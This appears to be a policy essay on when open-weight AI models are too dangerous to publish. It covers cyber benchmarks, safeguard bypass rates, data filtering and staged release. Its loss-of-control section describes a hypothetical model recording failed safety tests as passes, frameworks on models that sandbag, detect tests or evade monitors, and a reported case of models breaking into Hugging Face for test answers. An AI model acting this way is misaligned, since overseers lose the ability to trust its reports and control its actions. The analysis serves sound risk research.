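The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study by the AI security firm Irregular, also found the model much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. As recently as the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had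 scored zero on Irregular's own test of long attacks.

The 0 out of 41 result is reassuring about well-protected software such as Chrome. The one success in ten is less reassuring, because a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack can try ten. If each attempt cost about as much as one with GLM-5.2, all ten would cost less than $500.

The institutes tested the US models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a closed model that scores more than twice as high.

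The institutes described their work as preliminary and did not say what score would have made the weights too dangerous to publish. Their assessment gave defenders useful information but did not set a limit, and it came out after Moonshot had announced the release date for the weights.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). (Concordia AI is also Z.AI's partner on the risk framework described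 earlier.)

Three days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports both his warning and the details of Z.AI's training. OpenAI had signed the open letter only about three weeks earlier, but the two positions are consistent, because the letter opposes broad restrictions and Brockman was worried specifically about cyber skills.

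Whether GLM-5.3 was at the state of the art depends on the test. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes two that lead to very different conclusions. In CyberGym, a model must find flaws in source code and prove they are real by triggering an error. ExploitBench, described above, measures how far a model can get in exploiting a flaw.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
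| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |

(Z.AI's card labels the last row "Fable 5", while eWeek and DeepLearning.AI attribute the same scores to Mythos 5. If Z.AI did test Fable 5, that model's safeguards may have lowered its scores.)

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, 0.7 points ahead of Mythos 5. That lead amounts to ten or eleven of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 only once, so the order could easily be due to chance. Only 7.3 points separate the best model from the worst on CyberGym, compared with more than 50 on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 was 23.6 points behind Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also led on a third test, which counts completed exploits. GLM-5.3 completed 130 in six hours, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

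If developers had agreed not to publish any model that was ahead of the best closed one, Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 would have broken the agreement as measured by CyberGym, but stayed well within it as measured by ExploitBench. If they had instead agreed not to go far beyond Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, the release would have broken the agreement as measured by ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 22.2 points higher than Kimi K3.

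ExploitBench seems the better basis for a limit. A defender needs to find a flaw to fix it, and often wants proof that it is real, but seldom needs a complete attack. Similarly, China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but place lighter restrictions on tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

Training a model to find flaws can also make it better at exploiting them. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and says the model's cyber capability then developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 7.3 points higher than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, but 30 points higher at exploiting them. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.AI had not intended the increase in exploitation. A developer trying to help defenders may therefore produce a model that is much better at attacking, and will find out only if it tests both abilities.

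Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face has since recorded more than 410,000 downloads in one month. On 17 September CAISI assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but the leading models did better.

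These later tests weaken one argument against Brockman's warning. DeepLearning.AI had suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 was considerably stronger. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier, so even for this much larger advance, the gap was within AISI's range of four to seven months.

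Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had an interest in that result. Stronger safeguards would not have helped much once users could remove them, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights.

The two-week delay therefore mainly gave a head start to the selected partners and the projects whose flaws Z.AI had reported. Two weeks may be enough for a large company to patch its main products, but it is very little time for 269 projects to deal with 2,436 flaws and for all their users to install the fixes.

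### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less capable at cyber tasks. When it launched the model on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training but kept general coding tasks. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November.

The company also measured the effect of the removal, and developers seldom publish such measurements. It compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without this precaution, using an internal test that gives a model three attempts to exploit each of a set of real flaws. The unrestricted version succeeded on 90.5% of the flaws and K3.1 Pro on 81.0%. The failure rate therefore doubled, but K3.1 Pro still exploited most of the flaws and was better at such work than Kimi K3.

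Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Slow patching matters most for these flaws, because attackers can read about them while many users are still exposed. A success rate of 81% is high for a model that anyone would be able to download.

Moonshot defended its decision by saying it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier reports that Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

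This limit is relative, despite the word "absolute", because Moonshot's frontier is set by the best existing models, including closed ones. If a closed developer released a model that scored 95% on Moonshot's test, Moonshot's rule would allow it to publish a more dangerous model than before.

The baseline also includes closed models that attackers can use only with safeguards on. Moonshot could therefore give attackers a good deal more capability than they had without advancing the frontier.

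Moonshot's rule still constrains a developer close to the frontier, and it is more than most developers of open weights have offered. It would stop Moonshot from being the first to publish a new level of cyber ability, and it would give defenders with access to closed models some time to prepare. But outsiders can't check the comparison, because Moonshot made it on an internal test. Three months is also less than the four to seven months AISI measured in July, so Moonshot could follow its rule and still leave defenders with less time than they have now.

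## What each kind of developer does when a model crosses the threshold

Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer train equally capable models and find that both models would help a novice make a known biological weapon. The closed developer will usually add the filters and account checks it needs and then put its model on sale. The open-weight developer loses most such controls once it publishes the weights, so it may have to keep them private.

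### How closed developers proceed

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In biology, High means that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework does not require OpenAI to abandon a model at either level.

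In 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It tightened security around the model's development and tested its safeguards more rigorously, so that they would be adequate for deployment. It has since released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic responded in much the same way with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

Closed developers sometimes restrict who can use a model. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A company can still earn money from a restricted model, and can loosen or tighten the restrictions as it learns more.

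OpenAI acted as both a closed and an open developer in the summer of 2025. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and launched it with safeguards. Less than three weeks later it published the weights of gpt-oss. It could not rely on the same kind of safeguards for an open model, so the case for publishing depended much more on whether the model itself was dangerous.

### Whether this favours closed companies

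Critics of such thresholds can object that a rule is hardly neutral if it lets one company sell a dangerous model but stops another from giving away an equally capable one. The open-weight developer could still offer its model as a hosted service, but that model would then be closed. If every leading model eventually crosses the threshold, the rule will leave none of them open.

That would affect more than the developers' profits. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay by the American developer of the open-weight Inkling models, warns that expertise in training and deploying AI could become concentrated in a few companies. Everyone else would then be less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology.

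The reply is that open and closed models actually carry different risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

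A simple calculation shows how one rule can treat the two developers differently. Let h be the number of attempts, out of every 100 by would-be attackers, in which a model without safeguards would give serious help. Let s be the share of those that the safeguards prevent. The remaining risk is:

r = h × (1 − s)

Suppose h is 60 for both models and the limit on r is 10. If the closed developer's safeguards prevent 90% of the dangerous help, r is 6 and the developer can go ahead. If the open-weight developer's safeguards prevent only 10%, because most attackers use a copy without them, r is 54 and the developer can't go ahead.

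The same rule can stop the closed developer. If somebody finds an easy way around its safeguards and s falls to 50%, r rises to 30, and the developer has to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

This reply is good, but it depends on an honest estimate of s. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can override a closed model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, and that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. Independent tests of closed developers' safeguards would address the charge of favouritism better than changing the threshold would.

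### Judging a model by what others could turn it into

Developers have often assessed open-weight models by counting how many dangerous requests they refuse. This count only measures the model as published, but a determined attacker will use a modified version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

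Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. One professional team can remove a very large model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, even if few people have the skill to do this themselves. The developer therefore has to consider what the most capable group could do to the model, even if it worries mainly about novices.

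OpenAI tried to answer this question before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers modified the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level in both fields. In biology, they also compared it with leading open-weight models.

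The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

A test of refusals can be misleading. On a set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

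The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other open-weight models in the same way and so probably underestimated them. But they acknowledged that they might also have underestimated gpt-oss. On four biology tests run with an outside organisation, SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average.

OpenAI in effect used two limits. The absolute limit was a fixed level of danger, and the comparison with o3 helped show that gpt-oss was below it. The relative limit was based on a comparison with other open-weight models. Gpt-oss stayed within both, so OpenAI never had to decide what to do with a model that exceeded either one. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on the relative limit alone, because small advances add up. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

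Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling in 2026. With its refusals removed, the model gave no more uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models. Outside organisations also tested it before release and found no meaningful increase in real-world risk over those models.

The company regarded this comparison as important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a dangerous ability easier to use. A model that does no better than its rivals on a written test could still be more useful to a beginner if it can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, where it will no longer be able to point to a stronger model that people can already download.

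### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues set out what a developer should do if a model does prove dangerous. Their November 2026 framework applies only to models at or near the frontier, so most small developers would escape its stricter requirements. (It leaves out loss of control.)

They judge a model on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight. Once the weights are public, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer that nobody supervises.
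- **Threat source:** who or what might cause the harm. This includes the four groups of users described above, but also human error and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it after further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

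Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the first three against resilience in one overall judgement, rather than test each dimension separately.

The earlier calculation shows why they think an open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. If r can't exceed 10, then h can't exceed 10 / (1 − s). A closed developer whose safeguards prevent 90% of dangerous help can release a model with an h of up to 100, which means any level of capability, as long as the safeguards hold. An open-weight developer whose safeguards prevent 10% can only release a model with an h of up to about 11. It also has to allow for further training, because a model with an h of 8 when published could have an h of 15 after someone retrains it.

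This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues give no figure, and one would be hard to justify. They note that evaluators can easily overestimate how durable a model's safeguards are, so estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models.

They then sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Release decision |
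|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access or a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

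Closed and open-weight developers differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can add safeguards and sell its model to the public. An open-weight developer can do the same through a hosted service, but it can't publish the weights without giving up most of the safeguards that made the risk tolerable.

The framework leaves it unclear how a model gets from yellow to green. Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, but more testing doesn't by itself make a model less dangerous. A staged release only postpones the risk unless, before the model moves to green, it gets stronger built-in safeguards, defences in the outside world improve, or new evidence shows that the first assessment was too pessimistic.

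If a developer discovers that a published model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues suggest turning to hosting sites and other companies to limit the damage. Developers therefore have good reason to be cautious about borderline cases before release.

### Whether openness strengthens defence enough

Open weights can also make society more resilient, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. Tse and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers might raise their thresholds over time as the wider community finds threats and builds defences.

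Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI used the gpt-oss weights to build tools that classify unsafe content. Researchers studying open weights learned how shallow many models' refusals are, which developers need to know to make refusals stronger.

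Zhang, whose taxonomy of threat actors also appeared in 2026, doubts that defenders will benefit more than attackers. Defenders have to guard every route because an attacker needs only one successful exploit. AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

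If better defences doubled the limit on r in the earlier calculation from 10 to 20, the open-weight developer could publish a model with an h of up to about 22 instead of 11. To publish the original model, with an h of 60, it would need a limit of 54. The figures are invented, but they show that openness can strengthen defence considerably and still not make up for the loss of safeguards.

An improvement of that size is more plausible in cybersecurity than in biology, where defence is much slower. In both fields, attackers can use the weights from the first day, while defenders still have to build something with them.

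Many of the benefits of open models don't require the newest weights to be public. Hugging Face needed only a much weaker open model to investigate its breach, and selected companies can use a stronger model through a hosted service. It is therefore fair for a developer to raise its threshold because of defences that already exist, but risky to raise it because of defences it only hopes publication will produce.

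### What each option keeps and what it costs

Publishing everything and publishing nothing are not the only choices. The main options are:

| Option | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave hazardous material out of training | Public weights and most ordinary uses | Some legitimate science |
| Release in stages | The chance to stop before publishing the weights | Private and offline use until the last stage |
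| Give access to vetted users | Much defensive work and safety research | Access for anyone who can't pass the vetting |
| Delay | Openness in the end | Some of the model's value, as newer ones overtake it |
| Withhold the weights | The choice to publish later | The benefits of open weights in the meantime |

**Filtering the training data** is the only option that changes what information the published model contains. A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and further training can bring it out. If the model never learned the answer, someone has to supply it.

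In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated tests.

The effect was also unusually durable. Other safeguards usually give way within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models held out for up to 10,000. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the institute's technical staff named data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. (The other was auditing with full access to the weights.)

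Even so, filtering is far from a guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the relevant text. This is a serious weakness now that people routinely connect models to search tools, though an attacker still has to find the right material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering reduced specialised biological models' abilities in the targeted area, but that people with modest resources and the relevant data could restore them.

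How thoroughly a developer filters also matters. OpenAI screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a similar closed model whose biological data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found no substantial effect on biological ability. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they also lost many harmless documents.

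It is less clear that filtering can work for cybersecurity, because the material that teaches a model to attack often also teaches it to defend. After such filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro could still exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's own test. Biology may be easier because, as Thinking Machines argues, much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model is unlikely to work out from general principles. The company admits that a sufficiently capable model might still do so. O'Brien and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because they used models with 6.9 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026.

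Filtering also requires a developer to choose what to remove before training, and the developer may not find out that the filter failed until the end of an expensive run. It might then have to start again or fall back on another option.

Thinking Machines would release the model in stages. It would first give defenders access to a hosted version, let vetted defenders fine-tune it, and let vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. The public would then get monitored access. The last stage, which the company might never reach, would be publishing the weights. The company would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it.

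This gives a developer useful evidence about ordinary users and unsophisticated attackers. It is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker, who has every reason to behave well during the monitored stage and wait for the weights. Each stage also gives more people the opportunity to misuse the model. Thinking Machines says it has yet to settle what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, which is the most important part of the plan. (It also runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it may benefit if other developers adopt this approach.)

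**Access for vetted users.** A developer can let approved people use the model on its own servers or give them the weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. These users could run the model privately and study it fully, which hosted access seldom allows.

But every approved user would then have a copy that could leak or be stolen, and the developer couldn't recall it. If each of 200 recipients had a 1% chance of losing control of the weights in a year, independently of the others, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one leak. Hosted access is much safer for a really dangerous model. Either kind of vetting also tends to favour large, well-known organisations, although small ones often have the weakest defences.

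**Delay.** Waiting to release a model helps if someone uses the time well. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may be safer to publish once defences have improved. A few months might be enough for cyber defenders, but a model with dangerous biological capabilities might have to wait years. Newer models would probably have overtaken it by then, so its users would have lost most of its benefit.

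A developer can withhold the weights, which the UK AI Security Institute calls a strong defence against many of the risks of open-weight release. This is the safest choice for a model that remains dangerous after filtering and testing, and the developer can still release the weights later if circumstances change. Withholding is much less useful if a competitor publishes an equally capable model.

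If a developer discovers too late that it should have withheld a model, the institute suggests stopping downloads and publishing a safer replacement, so that the dangerous version becomes obsolete sooner. Most ordinary users would probably switch, but an attacker who already has the old version would have no reason to.

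## Autonomy and loss of control

All the limits described so far concern misuse, in which an attacker wants to make a weapon or break into a network and the developer asks how much its model would help. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways that people can't readily correct or stop. This can happen even if everyone involved means well, and a weapons limit may do little to prevent it.

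### Harm that nobody intends

Suppose a company filters weapons-related material out of a model's training data, and the model is also poor at hacking. An attacker would get more help from a search engine, so the model passes every weapons test. The company gives it the routine job of running safety tests on the next model and reporting the results. In training, the model earned rewards for finishing projects, and failed tests delay projects, so it begins to record some failures as passes. The company trusts the results, releases the next model and puts that one in charge of testing its successor. After a few rounds, nobody at the company knows how its models behave, and the engineers who used to check have moved to other work.

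The model did this without any dangerous knowledge. It needed only the access the company had given it and a tendency to hide bad news, and weapons tests measure neither. Measuring uplift doesn't help either, because uplift compares people who have a model with people who don't, and here no person is trying to do harm.

To assess the risk of losing control of a model, researchers have to ask both what it can do by itself and what it tends to do. Tendencies matter much less for misuse, since the attacker supplies the intention and can often train the model not to refuse.

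The two dangers overlap most in hacking. If the company had kept the test results on a protected machine, the model would have had to break in to change them, and a cyber test might have revealed that it could. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, though nobody had told them to. People regained control, so the lapse was brief, but it shows that the same skill can serve a criminal or a badly supervised model.

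In its 2026 framework, Meta counts a model acting autonomously among the ways a dangerous chemical or biological capability might cause harm before full deployment. A strict weapons limit would therefore remove some of the means an uncontrolled system could use to do damage. But it wouldn't affect a model that already has all the access it needs to cause harm, and companies have to give AI agents a good deal of access to get much work out of them.

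### What the frameworks cover

In its 2025 survey of safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum found consensus emerging on three areas of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes systems that pursue objectives nobody programmed and systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them. The Forum called these autonomy risks entirely novel and said that methods for assessing them were still evolving. All its members' frameworks covered at least two of the three areas, so a company could leave out autonomy and still be in line with the other members.

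Meta's first framework, from February 2025, left out autonomy and loss of control. Meta wanted to concentrate on the outcomes it considered most urgent rather than spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not plausibly present.

Fourteen months later it added loss of control. Meta now defines this as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the real world. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow, because many would be hard to foresee. It looks instead at two means of control that exist today, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it during use, and asks whether a model could defeat them. A model that reaches any of the initial checkpoints goes on to harder tests:

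| How control could fail | Initial checkpoint | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them | The model reliably completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | It does the research work of a senior engineer, or AI progress speeds up well beyond its historical rate |
| The model behaves differently in tests | It can change its performance selectively when testers set out to elicit this | It recognises tests and adapts its behaviour without detection |
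| The model escapes monitoring | It can do a main task and a competing side task at once | It identifies the monitor, then evades or disables it without detection |

These tests are surprisingly concrete for such a new field. Meta says it would recognise a substantial acceleration in AI progress if models mastered new benchmarks within six months of publication. This would have to happen in several fields, for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each, over 18 months.

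Meta also tests models' tendencies, but its thresholds look lenient. Its illustrative criteria for an acceptable model include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. If the MASK score is the share of cases in which a model is honest, a model could pass while being dishonest in 60% of them. Meta says it may revise these figures.

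Several routes to loss of control have no thresholds yet. Meta thinks existing tests are too immature to cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company, acquires money or computing power, or replicates itself. The same goes for people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI because they have come to depend on it, as the engineers did in the example above.

Unlike Meta, Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

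The omission is only partial, because Tse and colleagues take their "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from a companion framework for AI models in general, and these include loss of control. A developer that followed both documents would suspend the release of a model that crossed such a line. But Tse and colleagues argue for extra caution about open weights mainly when discussing misuse, and it is unclear whether that caution also applies to loss of control.

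Meta takes a similar view. It expects attackers to use released models for cyber, chemical and biological harm, but thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including purely internal use. If Meta and Z.AI are right, the risk of losing control gives a developer no special reason to keep weights private.

### Whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely

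The best argument that it doesn't is that the most capable systems are closed, and their developers use them internally before anyone else. If loss of control requires a very capable model, it will probably start inside one of those companies. The breach of Hugging Face by closed models under test fits this pattern.

But closed models are only a few months ahead of open ones. Suppose a company finds that its new model evades monitoring, and contains it with tighter access and better monitors. Soon afterwards, somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model with the same tendency, and thousands of people run it without those precautions. Control could then be lost through the open release, which might hardly have mattered if the company had failed to contain its own model.

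Openness may also make loss of control less likely by helping outsiders do safety research, although a developer could provide much of this benefit by giving vetted researchers full access.

Zuckerberg argues that wide distribution is itself a protection. In Meta's August 2026 essay, he wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, because no other system could then check them. He would prefer that many people and companies have competing agents with different goals, ideally built on models from several labs.

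The variety of models matters a great deal to this argument, because a million copies of one model share the same faults and so are not independent checks. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that many applications built on a few open models could fail together. One fault they mention, an ability to game monitoring after deployment, is very close to one of Meta's routes to loss of control, though they list it under accidents.

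Zuckerberg also recognises that an AI that improves itself could overtake everyone else with only a small share of the world's computing power. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power and everyone else kept the old methods, it would have the equivalent of 200 units to everyone else's 98. He proposes that several labs put enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive, while people direct the large majority of computing power towards their own goals. In his example, however, people already direct 98% of it and still fall behind. His proposal works only if improvements spread quickly, which publishing weights might help with, or if several labs make them at about the same time.

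The case against publishing a model's weights starts with the control the developer gives up. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei included serious alignment problems among the dangers that may be greater with open weights, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw the models. An alignment problem here means that a model pursues something other than what people want from it. A closed developer that discovers one can stop serving the model the same day.

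Publishing a model's weights also removes one obstacle to a runaway system. A closed model trying to copy itself to another computer would have to steal its own weights, while an open-weight model could download them. It would still need computing power that someone would have to pay for, so the difference is modest for now. The difference would matter more if models could earn money and rent computers by themselves.

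Tests of a model's tendencies are also less informative when its weights are published. A developer can estimate the worst a model could do by training it intensively in a dangerous subject, but can't test how every later version will tend to behave. Even further training that looks harmless can weaken safeguards, so a user might make a model less controllable without knowing it.

The remaining claim, that there is no substantial evidence of a difference, may well be true, but it means little unless people have looked for that evidence, which would be hard to find. Suppose open and closed models each cause 100 lapses in control in a year. The closed developers monitor their services and catch 50. Nobody monitors most copies of the open models, and their users report only 5. Closed models would then appear ten times as dangerous, even though both kinds caused the same number of lapses.

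Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. They also note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release evidence less reliable too. They leave out loss of control because of these problems, which are instead a reason to be unsure about it.

They demand less evidence when the risk is misuse. They don't wait for a record of attacks before recommending lower thresholds for open weights, because developers lose control of the weights once they are released. The same reasoning applies when the threat comes from the model itself. Open release probably adds little to the risk of losing control of today's weaker models, but that doesn't justify assuming the same of models that can evade monitors or do AI research unaided.

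### Weighing deaths from misuse against a larger risk

If open weights reduced the risk of losing control of AI enough, it might be worth publishing a model that had crossed a weapons limit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered this possibility in 2025 when he asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said it couldn't rule out serious biological uplift from Claude Opus 4.

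Greenblatt estimated that this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most years would have no catastrophe, but there would be a small extra chance of a pandemic each year. He put the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million and thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from Covid-sized pandemics alone would take an increase of about 0.33 points. The estimate is rough, and he called it quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would attempt such an attack.

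Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large. To match the damage, publishing the models would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering them as closed services. If nothing else were at stake, he would have judged publication harmful.

But Greenblatt worried most about far more capable systems taking over. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With about 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times the yearly toll from misuse. If a year of open release reduced this larger risk by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

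He thought it probably would. Researchers outside the large companies could train open models however they liked and study their internal workings, and the public would become more aware of what AI could do. Both might help prevent a takeover.

The argument's weakness is that it depends almost entirely on the direction of a very small effect. If open release instead raised the larger risk by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could do some harm of this kind, for example by helping people outside the leading companies make AI more capable. It is hard to be confident about the direction of such a small effect, and the 100,000 deaths are much less speculative than the lives that open release might save.

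His practical conclusions were more cautious than the calculation. He would not campaign for publication, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thought that people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against publication at this level of capability, partly because fighting supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. He still wanted developers to test for biological uplift, filter virology out of training data, support the screening of DNA orders and keep their safety promises.

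One critic replied that Greenblatt had overestimated how much open weights benefit research, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could hold back their largest models with little loss to research. Researchers could still use models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which are designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*). The objection is good, but it should weaken as better tools make large models easier to study, and some kinds of deception may appear only in the most capable models. Greenblatt accepted that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access.

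Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and replicate by themselves. The first condition may now be close. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, and that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, designed a chip to run a small model built on Kimi K3's own architecture. Neither example shows a 1.5-fold speed-up, but it would be unwise to apply Greenblatt's 2025 verdict to the open models of 2027.

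Greenblatt takes catastrophic risk very seriously but does not regard the weapons limit as decisive, and would tolerate some models that crossed it while drawing a firmer line at autonomy. A developer that follows only a weapons limit might publish a model that could automate AI research if the model was weak in virology.

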